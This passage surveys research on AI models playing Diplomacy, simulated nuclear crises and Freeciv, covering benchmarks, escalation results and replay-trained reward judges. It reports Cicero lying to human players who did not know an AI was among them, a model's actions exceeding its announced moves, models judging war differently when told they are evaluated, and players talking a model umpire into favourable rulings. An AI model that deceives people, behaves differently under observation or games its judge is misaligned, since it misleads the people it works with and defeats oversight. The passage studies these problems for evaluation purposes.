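Whether Cicero's conduct would appear outside the game matters more to a developer than whether it was bad within the game. Diplomacy players accept that an ally may lie about a fleet, but a company that lies about a delivery date may face legal action. The archive records players' lies but not the rules and shared understanding that permit them, so a model that imitates it learns to lie without learning when lying is allowed. The permission also has limits within the game. The league's players had agreed to be misled about armies, but nobody had told them that one of their opponents was an AI.

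Meta tried to remove lies from the training data for one of its models, but such filtering removes only the lies that the detector catches. Much of the remaining deception, including strategic silence and friendly moves before an attack, is hard to call a lie. A developer who trained a negotiator on Diplomacy records would need to test it in settings where people expect the truth, and check what it leaves out as well as what it says.

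### Language models as players

Wongkamjan and colleagues also asked how much Cicero's conversation contributed to its success. Cicero won 20 of their 24 games, but only 11 per cent of its attempts to persuade people to change their moves succeeded, compared with 21 per cent of people's attempts to persuade one another. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added an average of 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero's results are good evidence for anchored planning but much weaker evidence that it had learned to negotiate from 12.9 million messages.

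More recent language models can play the full game without training on Diplomacy records. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each model played France 20 times against six copies of a small language model. Larger models generally scored higher, although 6 to 14 per cent of orders contained errors. OpenAI's o3 outscored the Chinese model Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation, but by only 0.65 with it. The researchers suggest that promises limited o3's score. With so few games, however, chance would produce a drop of this size roughly one time in three.

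Recent evidence suggests that language models don't play as people do, so developers can't simply use them to generate unlimited "human" records. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that people and models can negotiate quite differently, and cites work in which changing the prompt alone turned a cooperative model adversarial. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, had people and models play rock-paper-scissors against opponents with fixed habits. The leading models spotted the habits faster than people did. The paper concludes that such models are not reliable stand-ins for people in strategic settings. Diplomacy gives players far more ways to differ than rock-paper-scissors does.

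An adviser trained to stay close to how experienced officials act would therefore need records of officials' decisions. The International Crisis Wargame, one of the larger sources of this kind, has 115 teams, and Meta had about a thousand times as many games. The adviser would also copy those officials' mistakes unless the developer had a separate way to judge their moves, such as the replayed games used in *Freeciv*.

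## Language models as players in simulated military crises

Officials leave few records of how they act in a crisis, but language models can play a crisis game thousands of times. If the models played as officials do, a developer could use them to supply the missing examples. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made one of the earliest direct comparisons. They gave the same game to 214 national security experts and to three OpenAI models that newer models have since replaced.

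### Experts and models in a US–China crisis

The game takes place near Taiwan in 2026. Chinese militia boats crowd an American aircraft carrier and its escorts, and militia members shoot at a US helicopter. The experts formed 48 teams, which played the deputies who advise the president. The president's first priority is to protect American lives, followed by protecting the ships and avoiding escalation.

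In the first move, a team chooses from seven rules for opening fire. It can hold fire unless fired upon, for example, or switch on a new AI defence system that picks targets and may also fire on its own. By the second move, the president has used the system, whatever the team advised, and it has killed Chinese fishermen. The team then picks any combination of fourteen responses, including diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and an attack. The researchers varied the system's accuracy, the crew's training and China's reaction to the deaths.

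The models received the same briefing and menus, along with descriptions of six imaginary team members and an instruction to behave as people would. In each game, a single model wrote the whole team's discussion and then stated the team's decisions. Each model played 80 games in the main comparison.

| | Experts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options chosen about as often as by the experts | – | 16 of 21 | 10 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
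| Aggressive second move after an aggressive first move | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Aggressive second move after a cautious first move | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

"About as often" means only that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 teams, chance could explain a gap of up to about 18 percentage points on an option that half of them chose. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, matched the experts most often. But when the researchers added the president's priorities to its briefing, it chose to fire at Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

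The researchers scored aggression as the number of aggressive options a team chose minus the number of de-escalatory ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to the experts' score when they wrote out a discussion before deciding, while GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts. But the score counts twelve of the fourteen responses in the second move as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo. Longer discussions also led the models to pick more options, which may explain some of their apparent aggression.

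The simulated discussions differed greatly from the experts'. Each imaginary member usually spoke once, stated a preference and agreed with the others, even when the instructions called for disagreement. In the International Crisis Wargame, by contrast, one head of state reported that the cabinet had overruled a nuclear strike. The members' backgrounds also had little effect on the simulated teams. Lamparth and colleagues described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, then everyone as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in the team's choices. A developer who generated a thousand such games would mostly get repeated examples of one team's habits.

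### What agreement with experts proves

A model that matched the experts on all 21 options could still give bad advice. The designers wrote the game so that no option was best, and a team's first move did not affect the second. The experts never learned whether holding fire would have kept the peace. Their expertise alone is also weak evidence that their choices were good, since experts on conflict predicted only 32 per cent of the decisions in Green's cases.

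Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. All three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. In a real crisis, this might have led to American deaths or prevented a war, and the game doesn't show which. The comparison can still identify decisions that should be investigated, such as a model ordering an attack that no expert team ordered.

NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game about an Arctic war in which an AI system played Russia against NATO. One test was whether experts would find the system's behaviour realistic. An AI that experts find realistic would be a more convincing opponent for training officers, but if the experts misunderstand Russia, they will approve of an AI that shares their misunderstanding. To find out who understands Russia better, researchers would have to ask both the experts and the AI to predict real Russian decisions.

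### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play against each other instead of imitating people. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

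On each turn, a model first assesses the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's honesty. It then forecasts the opponent's next action and gives a confidence level. Next, it announces an action and chooses the one it will actually take, which may be different. Both sides act at the same time. Payne can therefore compare every forecast and announcement with what happened. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of violence, but at higher levels they usually went further than announced.

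The models choose from thirty described actions. Payne gave each action a number, which the models do not see.

| Value | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender |
| 0 | Return all forces to their original positions |
| 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions and conventional fighting, up to all-out war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, a test explosion, a threat against enemy forces |
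| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to launch a full nuclear attack |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

Accidents can also push an action up by one to three steps. Any action at 125 or above has between a 5 and 15 per cent chance of such an accident, and the opponent doesn't learn that it was one. On the nineteenth turn of one game, GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident turned them into an attack on the enemy's cities.

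The models also had to write their reasoning before acting, but good reasoning did not always lead to caution. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, then threatened the enemy's cities on the same turn. A judge model that rated only the reasoning might have given Claude credit for self-awareness.

### What the 95 and 76 per cent measure

The figure that attracted most attention was that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games, meaning that at least one side reached 450 or higher in 20 of the 21. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond a nuclear alert.

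The count could slightly overstate nuclear strikes, because the threats at 850 and 950 are above 450 and are therefore included even if nobody has fired a nuclear weapon. The effect is probably small, since Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before any nuclear use. His counts for the top of the scale also include actions that accidents had moved up the scale.

The 76 per cent is the share of games that reached 850 or higher, meaning at least a threat against cities. A side reached 1000, all-out nuclear war, only three times, twice by accident and once by Gemini's deliberate choice. Payne also reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts, in 95 per cent of games. Panda and Reddie describe this figure as the share of games in which at least one side did so, but that share was 100 per cent.

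Each game gave the models many chances to use nuclear weapons, and across all the games the two sides made 658 choices over 329 turns. Payne counts 28 choices at 450 or above, excluding any made on the last turn of a game. If both sides had made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, so between about 4 and 11 per cent of choices reached that level. In the second scenario of the International Crisis Wargame, where each human team made only one decision, 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons. The situations differ too much for a close comparison, but comparing 95 with 9 per cent greatly exaggerates how much readier the models were to use nuclear weapons.

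### How the game rewarded escalation

The rules gave the models a strong reason to escalate. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more violent action gained territory, and it gained more when the difference in violence was larger. A five-point lead won the game. Nuclear fighting destroyed both sides' forces, but neither side lost points for deaths. The models could see how much territory they held, but not the numbers assigned to their actions.

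Another rule made the first nuclear strike especially valuable. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, the program counted a threat against cities as only 350, rather than its full value, when calculating territorial changes. Payne added this rule to separate talk from action, but it also meant that neither side's strongest threats could gain much territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon.

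No model chose any of the eight concessions. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may have made surrender hard for the models to learn, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the game's scoring, a concession gave up territory and earned nothing in return.

Some of the instructions also encouraged nuclear use. In one scenario, both sides were told that the enemy was about to strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the briefing said that all options had to be considered if the alternative was national annihilation. Payne replies that the instructions did not dictate the models' choices, because the models behaved very differently under identical instructions. Payne is right, but the instructions could still have made all three models more aggressive.

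Deadlines seem to have had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It reached 450 or higher in all eight games with a scenario deadline, but on only one of six sides in games without one, counting both sides of its game against itself. Against the other models, it won six of its eight games with a deadline and none of its four without. In a contest over mineral deposits that ended after 15 turns, it explained a nuclear strike by writing that "there is no future turn to recover". SIGNAL's designers worried about a similar endgame effect in people. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, often with higher stakes, so Payne cannot isolate the deadline's effect.

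Training a model to win this game would punish restraint. GPT-5.2 was the most cautious model in the games without deadlines, and it lost all of them except the one against itself, which ended without a knockout. Rewarding it for winning would push it towards the nuclear strikes that helped it win other games.

### Training texts or the aims of the game

Panda and Reddie blame the texts the models are trained on. Books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve much more than backing down. Governments' public statements also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only if an enemy believes the threat. Officials express their doubts in private, so training data can't include them. Jacquelyn Schneider, who has run similar experiments, reached much the same view. The Decoder quotes her saying "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", a famously aggressive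 American general, though she added that nobody really knows why.

Panda and Reddie also wrongly credit Payne with the idea that training on human ratings makes models escalate. Payne suggests that this training made GPT-5.2 more restrained, until a deadline made restraint look like certain defeat. He can't confirm this, because he has no access to OpenAI's training methods.

League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the game itself produced Payne's results. In their own tests, two AI-run nuclear powers with a border dispute chose their own goals and described their moves freely. The two sides avoided war, even after one of them, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When Red was then told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say that this cannot settle the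 cause. Their game also lacked two features of Payne's, a fixed menu of moves and, at first, a stated aim.

Payne's results count against any explanation that relies on only one of these causes. GPT-5.2 had the same training in every game, yet its behaviour changed greatly between scenarios. The scenario cannot explain everything either, because in a crisis about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond an alert.

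The two pairs of writers also disagree about whether games between models should be called wargames. Panda and Reddie call this a category error, because a wargame is a way to study human judgement. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) adds that models do not hold personal grudges or forget things as people do. Payne had simulated some forgetting by limiting most of what a model saw of its opponent's record to the last five turns, but he chose that limit himself and did not base it on measurements of people. League and Dawson answer that governments will increasingly use AI to help make decisions, so researchers need to study how the AI behaves too. Both pairs accept that games between models reveal little about how people would fight a war, but a developer who wants to check an AI adviser needs to test the model's behaviour.

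### Asking about nuclear weapons without a game to win

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) keeps a game's fixed set of options but has no contest and no score. The researchers gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the details and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the half of the scenarios that concern a crisis, the model recommends no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

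The share of answers recommending a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended actual nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers. Including nuclear weapons among the options is therefore not enough to make models use them.

The models' advice was often inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not others. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

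Models also gave different advice to different countries, recommending nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the best advice may differ. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most about 8 percentage points. The benchmark has no human answers to the same questions, so it cannot show whether experts would be steadier or more restrained.

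### Changing only the language

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested the effect of wording more directly. A model advises a fictional country in a board game. The first nine rounds are fixed, and the model makes only the last decision. Its country has nuclear weapons, the opponent has none, and a launch guarantees victory. The prompt never mentions civilians or ethics. Touchent used the board-game setting because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

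Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much less likely to launch when the prompt was in Japanese. The percentages below come from 30 runs each.

| Position before the last round | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Even | 93% | 17% |
| Already certain to win | 40% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate also fell, from 53 to 13 per cent, when its country was already certain to win. But five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language, so switching to Japanese is not a general safeguard.

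Because a poor translation could have changed the meaning of the prompt, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude which language to reason in. Claude launched 93 per cent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese, which suggests that the reasoning language matters more than the translation. The instruction to reason in English, a single sentence with no strategic content, itself raised the launch rate from 40 per cent to 93 per cent.

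In its Japanese reasoning, Claude often mentioned moral costs and the loss of millions of lives. When it answered in English for the country that was certain to win, it launched in 1 of the 13 answers that used moral language and 11 of the 17 that did not. Touchent chose the list of moral words after reading the answers, so this result is exploratory. He suggests that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons contain more about their victims. This would support Panda and Reddie's view that training texts matter, but he could not inspect the models' training data, and several other models that can write Japanese showed no such effect.

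Telling a model that it is being tested can change its advice. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) collected 12,800 judgements about starting a war from 20 models. One sentence signalling that they were being evaluated changed both how willing the models were to use force and which considerations were associated with that willingness.

### One model in three studies

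All three of the nuclear studies included GPT-5.2, and its behaviour varied enormously between them.

| Setting | How often GPT-5.2 used or recommended nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Benchmark: recommend an action, no score | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne's game, no scenario deadline | 1 of 6 sides |
| Payne's game, with a deadline | 8 of 8 sides |
| Touchent's game in English: told to win, no retaliation possible | 90 of 90 answers |

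Payne's figures cover whole games and count anything at 450 or above, so they can't be compared directly with single answers. The settings also differ in several ways, including whether the enemy can strike back. But the pattern fits League and Dawson's suspicion that models use nuclear weapons much more readily when the game gives them something to win.

Human players may respond in the same way. They used nuclear weapons more often in SIGNAL, which had a score and a winner, than in the International Crisis Wargame, which had neither, though SIGNAL's players also had more opportunities to use them.

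### An experiment to find the cause

League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one unchanging model version. Some runs would give the players an aim and others would let them choose their own, and in each group some players would pick from a menu while others described their moves freely. They would later test whether the findings hold for other models. Testing everything together would show more clearly whether the causes depend on one another. A full version could combine:

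- three aims: none, winning the disputed land, or settling the dispute without nuclear weapons
- two ways to move: a fixed menu or free text
- four models, including one that developers have trained further on texts about de-escalation, and the same model without that training

This makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 combinations. The crisis, weapons, deadline and language would have to stay the same in all of them. The rule for moving territory would also have to stay the same, because a model might otherwise respond to the scoring rather than to its stated aim. People who do not know which version they are reading should decide whether a free-text move counts as nuclear use.

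The results for one model and two of the aims could go into the same kind of equation that Reddie and Goldblum used for SIGNAL:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁A + b₂M + b₃AM

Here *p* is the probability of nuclear use in a game, *A* is 1 if the model must win the land and 0 if it has no stated aim, and *M* is 1 if it chooses from a menu and 0 if it writes freely. A large b₁ would support League and Dawson. A large b₂ would mean that the menu itself encourages nuclear use. The value of b₃ shows whether the menu has a larger or smaller effect when the model must win the land. If Panda and Reddie's explanation is right, the model with extra training on de-escalation will use nuclear weapons less often than the same model without that training.

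About 80 games per combination would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 20 to 40 per cent. That comes to 1,920 games, which is feasible because models play quickly. Finding out whether an aim affects one model more than another would take about twice as many games. Even then, the results would apply only to these models in this crisis and might differ in another.

### Language models as umpires

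Free-text moves need an umpire, and the cheapest one is another language model. Many of the open-ended games that Matlin and colleagues reviewed allow models to serve as both players and umpires. Payne avoided the need for such an umpire by having a program apply fixed rules.

Organisers can catch an inconsistent umpire by asking it the same question twice, but an umpire can also give the same wrong ruling every time. Suppose a nuclear threat really makes an opponent back down 25 per cent of the time, while an umpire trained on books about deterrence rules that it works 60 per cent of the time. If success gains 3 points and failure costs 2, the average value of a threat is:

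- in reality: 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.75
- according to the umpire: 0.60 × 3 − 0.40 × 2 = +1.00

A model trained on these rulings would learn to make threats that cause harm in reality. Playing more games would only make it more confident. Using a different model as the umpire may not help much, because both could have learned from the same books.

Players might also talk the umpire into a favourable ruling. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) describes a test for this in a role-playing game. The umpire must decide whether an action needs a dice roll or succeeds automatically, and each action has a fixed correct answer. The player describes the same action neutrally, with an appeal to authority, with false logic or with an important fact left out. A developer could test a crisis umpire by describing a plan to jam enemy radar, first in plain words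 and then in confident military jargon. If the ruling changes, training against that umpire will reward players for sounding persuasive.

Panda and Reddie recommend a smaller role, in which a model helps human organisers judge whether an unusual move is plausible. This keeps a person in charge, but it prevents errors only if that person sometimes overrules the model. Organisers could check for this by having experts rule on a random sample of moves before seeing the model's ruling.

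### Finding faults without proving safety

One game can show that a model is capable of making a dangerous choice, but a run of safe games is much weaker evidence that it won't. Claude played 14 sides in Payne's tournament and never chose all-out nuclear war. If its true risk were 19 per cent per side, it would still avoid that choice in all 14 about one time in twenty. Lowering this upper limit from 19 per cent to one in a thousand would take roughly 3,000 games without such a choice.

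Those games would also have to resemble the crises in which people use the model. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's games without deadlines might have called it safe, and would have missed how it behaved as a deadline approached. Crisis games are therefore useful for stress-testing a model and finding situations in which its behavior needs repair, but a model that passes them may still be unsafe.

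Simulated crises can also provide some training labels that do not depend on knowing how a crisis ends. If two prompts differ only in language, the advice should be the same, and a developer could penalise a model when it is not. But GPT-5.2 would have got a nearly perfect score for consistency on Touchent's prompts by launching almost every time. The developer would also need cases where the right answer is clear, such as one in which a country is already certain to win and has no reason to launch.

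## Freeciv: scoring a position by how replayed games turn out

Computer strategy games make it easy to find out how a different decision would have turned out, which is impossible after most crisis games. The program can save a position, play on from it several times and compare the results. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, a study from October 2026, used such replays to train a judge model, and then used the judge to train an AI player.

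The researchers used Freeciv, a free game modelled on *Civilization*, in which players found cities, develop technologies, and negotiate or fight with their neighbours. Their AI agent ran one of four civilisations for up to 120 turns, and the game's built-in bots ran the other three. A scoreboard shows each player a running score based on citizens, technologies, wonders, culture and similar achievements.

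### Scoreboard traps

The running score would make a convenient reward because it is available every turn, but it often favours the wrong player. Under the game's main rules, a city loses two citizens when it produces settlers, and citizens count towards the score. A player who expands can therefore fall behind one who doesn't, then overtake them once the new cities grow.

The researchers call a pair of positions a scoreboard trap when the one with the higher current score leads to the worse result. In their example, game A has the higher current score until turn 50, although game B's positions already lead to higher final scores.

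For example, suppose position A has 20 points at turn 40 and position B has 16. Eight replays from A end with 22, 25, 19, 24, 21, 26, 20 and 23 points, an average of 22.5. Eight replays from B end with 31, 35, 28, 33, 30, 36, 29 and 34, an average of 32. The researchers count a pair only if the gap between the averages is more than twice its standard error, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. The gap is 9.5 and its standard error is about 1.35, so this pair counts. It is a trap because A had the higher score at turn 40 but the lower average at the end.

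The team measured how often this happens in eight games, using the number that each game naturally shows its players.

| Game | Visible measure | Pairs that are traps |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race | 8% |
| Catan | Public victory points | 14% |
| Chess | Value of remaining pieces | 16% |
| Hearts | Penalty points so far | 18% |
| Freeciv, main rules | Running score | 26% |
| 2048 | Running score | 31% |
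| Go, small board | Area held | 39% |
| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% |

In Othello, someone who always bet on the position with the smaller disc lead would be right about two-thirds of the time. But the percentages depend on who is playing. The researchers generated most of these games with deliberately weak or partly random programs, and traps might be more or less common in games between experts.

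Freeciv's traps are most common early on, making up 55 per cent of pairs in the first tenth of the game and 8 per cent in the last tenth. The score is also less informative in longer games. The correlation between current and final scores averaged 0.81 in ten 60-turn games but only 0.12 in ten 80-turn games.

Most of these pairs compare positions from different games, so one player might have had a better map. To rule this out, the researchers also compared games that their agents had played from the same saved start. Of these same-start pairs, 18 to 23 per cent were traps up to turn 69 and 7 to 10 per cent were traps after that, so differences between maps cannot explain all the traps.

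### From a saved position to a label

To label a position, the researchers' software makes eight copies of the saved game and gives each a different random seed. Bots take over all four civilisations, including the one whose position is being judged, and play each copy to the end. The position's value is the average of that civilisation's eight final scores. For positions from the AI agent's own games, the researchers instead used that single game's final score.

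Each training example is a pair of positions, at most ten turns apart, with a label showing which has the higher value. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, on 10,800 of these pairs. The model reads a text description of what the player could see, including every player's score and the player's own gold, technologies, cities and units. It predicts which position will end better. The researchers present each test pair in both orders and average the answers, because language models can favour whichever option comes first.

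They also trained the same model to predict the final score directly. On a set of traps where the comparison judge was right 69 per cent of the time, this version was right 52 per cent, barely better than chance. It had learned the scores of its training positions but could not predict those of new positions well. It had only 2,583 training positions, so more data might have helped.

### From comparisons to a reward

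A judge that only compares pairs does not measure how much a move has improved the position. The researchers therefore have the judge estimate the probability that the current position will beat each of a few reference positions whose final scores they know. The average of these probabilities shows where the current position ranks among the references, and the score at that rank is the position's estimated value, Φ.

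Suppose the four reference positions ended with 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, and the judge gives the current position a 90, 80, 50 and 20 per cent chance of beating them. These chances average 60 per cent, so Φ is the 60th percentile of the reference scores, which is 28 points when interpolated between the second and third.

Each decision then gets credit for the changes in estimated value that follow it:

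A_t = [Φ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)] + λ[Φ(s_(t+2)) − Φ(s_(t+1))] + … + λ^(T−t)[R − Φ(s_T)]

- A_t is the credit for decision *t*. Training makes decisions with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely.
- s_t is the position before decision *t*, and s_T is the last position the judge evaluates.
- Φ(s) is the estimated value of a position.
- R is the score with which the game really ended.
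- λ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later changes. The researchers set it to 0.9.

Suppose the estimate is 28 before a player builds settlers, 31 afterwards and 33 at the last position, and the game ends with 35 points. Building the settlers earns 3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 ≈ 6.4. If the running score replaced Φ, the first term would probably be negative, because the city has just lost two citizens.

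If λ were 1, the intermediate estimates would cancel out and the credit would be R − Φ(s_t), the final score minus the estimate before the decision. A lower λ gives more weight to what happened soon after the decision. This helps with credit assignment but makes the credit more sensitive to the judge's mistakes.

The choice of reference positions also affects training. In one run, the agent's scores declined slightly with reference positions whose games had ended with 7 to 33 points, and improved slightly after the researchers switched to a set that ranged from 2 to 36. The researchers therefore update the references as the agent improves, and keep a new set only if its estimates still rank recent games reasonably well.

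### How well the judge recognises traps

The researchers tested the judge on games it had not seen in training. They gave the same pairs to five leading OpenAI language models and to Qwen2.5-7B as it was before training.

| Judge | Traps | Other pairs | Traps under unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge | 77.5% | 87.8% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 26.0% | 76.6% | 24.1% |
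| Five leading models | 26–34% | 79–82% | 20–49% |

The untrained models did worse on traps than chance, which is 50 per cent. They apparently tended to choose the player with the higher score. Warning them that visible scores can mislead raised the leading models' accuracy on traps only to between 32 and 38 per cent.

If 26 per cent of pairs are traps, as in the main rules, choosing the higher score is right 74 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the untrained models on traps, would do slightly worse, at about 69 per cent. The trained judge would be right about 85 per cent of the time.

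The trained judge also uses the score, along with other information. It still recognised 69 per cent of traps when the researchers hid every score from it, but only 11 per cent when they showed it nothing but the scores.

In the experiment most useful to a developer choosing between kinds of feedback, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on the same 3,592 pairs. One copy learned from the replayed outcomes, and the other from the preferences of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model. The copy trained on outcomes recognised 61.0 per cent of traps, and the other recognised 39.1 per cent. Both scored below the main judge, which had about three times as many training pairs.

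GPT-5.6 Sol had agreed with the replays on 68 per cent of the training pairs overall, but on only 49 per cent of the traps, where the score misleads. A model trained on its preferences therefore learned the same mistakes. The team trained each copy only once and the margins of error just touch, but the experiment is still good evidence that a preference model can pass on its own short-sightedness, as Turtel and colleagues warned.

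The researchers did not test human judges. A skilled Freeciv player might know that early expansion helps in the long run, or might favor the higher score, as the models did. The result is therefore a reason to distrust AI preferences about unfinished games, but it does not show that replays produce better labels than people do.

### What the agent gained

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, another small language model, to play using three kinds of reward: the final score alone, the running score, and a reward based on the judge. Training started with 20 turns left in the game, then moved back to 40, 80 and 120. After each stage, the researchers measured how much the model's average final score had risen on 45 starting positions that it had not trained on. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

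The last two rewards in the table apply only to full games. Each uses one of the simpler rewards at the start of the game and shifts gradually to the judge around turn 35.

| Reward | Gain, 20 turns left | 40 left | 80 left | 120 left | Final score, full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 | 23.21 |
| Running score | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 | 23.29 |
| Judge | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 | 21.30 |
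| Running score, then judge | – | – | – | 5.21 | 22.37 |
| Final score, then judge | – | – | – | 5.15 | 23.35 |

The judge did best with 80 turns left, when its reward produced a gain of 8.94 points, compared with 5.04 for the final score. The judge's reward was ahead in all three runs, by 0.7, 6.9 and 4.2 points. With so few runs, chance would produce an average gap this large about one time in six.

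The gain is also partly catching up, because each agent began a stage where its own earlier training had left it, and the judge's agents had improved less with 40 turns left. In the run with the largest gain, 11.6 points, the agent apparently finished the 80-turn stage with 52.4 points, the lowest result of any agent trained on a single reward. If so, it started with about 40.8, almost the same as the 40.7 scored by an untrained model.

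Over full games, the best agent that used the judge scored about the same as the one trained only on final scores, averaging 23.35 points compared with 23.21, so the study does not show that adding the judge produced a better player. The agent trained only on the judge's reward did worse, averaging 21.30, and its opponents wiped it out in 10 per cent of games, compared with about 4 per cent for agents trained on the two simpler rewards. Training clearly improved play, since the untrained model averaged 7.38 points and the best agent that relied on prompting alone averaged 13.23.

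One reason is that the judge predicts poorly at the start of the game. In turns 10 to 29, its estimates correlated at only about 0.1 with the final scores of the agents' own games, compared with 0.35 for the running score. The running score also predicted these games better at every later stage, partly because most of what a player has built still counts at the end. The judge does add information that the score lacks, and it added the most with 80 turns left.

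A judge can therefore recognise traps without being good at training a player. A developer who saw only the 77.5 per cent figure might expect a much stronger player than the judge produced.

### What the labels depend on

A label from replays measures how a position turns out when particular players continue the game. Suppose a civilisation has a large army next to a weak neighbour. Bots that seldom attack continue to feed an idle army, so the replays end with an average of 24 points. A skilled attacker would have reached 40. A second, peaceful position leads to 30 points whoever plays it. The labels therefore rank the peaceful position higher, which is correct if the bots continue the game but wrong if the attacker does.

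Training on these labels could therefore teach an agent to avoid positions that only a better player can use. The researchers reduced this problem by including games that the agent had played. A developer could reduce it further by having the current agent continue the saved games, which the software allows. The developer would then have to repeat the replays as the agent improved.

The labels also depend on the rules. The researchers tested the judge under Freeciv's older rules, where settlers cost one citizen instead of two, cities can stand closer together and most units need no food. Its accuracy on traps fell from 77.5 to 59.2 per cent. GPT-6 Astra recognised 49 per cent of these traps, close enough that the judge's lead may be due to chance. The judge was probably still more useful than the scoreboard. Traps made up 39 per cent of these pairs, and at that rate the judge would be right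 about 68 per cent of the time overall and the scoreboard 61 per cent. But a real economy differs from Freeciv far more than the two sets of rules differ from each other.

Someone also has to choose a final score and when to measure it, and the study uses the civilisation's own score at turn 120. A library finished on turn 118 has almost no time to raise that score, so it looks like a waste in the replays, although it might be valuable by turn 200. This is another form of the endgame effect. The final score uses the same formula as the running score, so the study shows that an early score can predict a later one badly, but not that either measures something worth pursuing. A government that cared about how its people lived would need a different formula, which could reverse many of the labels.

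Replays become less informative as the horizon grows. In the ten 60-turn games, the average score of eight replays had a correlation of 0.98 with the game's actual final score. In the 80-turn games the correlation was 0.58, and for early positions it was between 0.10 and 0.39. This was still better than the running score, but it shows that adding only 20 turns can make a label much noisier. More replays would give a better average but could not remove the luck in any single game.

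A developer could replay each pair with weaker and stronger bots, two sets of rules and two end dates, and keep only the pairs whose label stays the same. This would discard many pairs, but a judge trained on the rest would depend less on one designer's choices.

### What could replace the game engine

Replay labels are possible because Freeciv's software determines exactly what follows each move. A ministry considering mobilisation has no such program, so the consequences of its decision have to be determined some other way.

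A language model could simulate the outcomes. Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot on ratings given after a simulated purchase, with Llama-3.1-70B playing both the customer and the outside world. They also scored real customers' purchases. A product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Real customers averaged 0.43 with the chatbot trained on these later ratings and −0.16, worse than buying nothing, with the one trained on immediate ratings.

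Training with hindsight also seemed to make the chatbot slightly more truthful outside shopping. On a group of tests of whether a model invents facts, accuracy was 44 per cent for the original model, 50 per cent after training with hindsight and 43 per cent after training on immediate ratings.

Hindsight helps only if the chatbot's answer cannot influence the simulation. In a border crisis, a developer could therefore show the simulator the decision to mobilise but not the adviser's argument for it.

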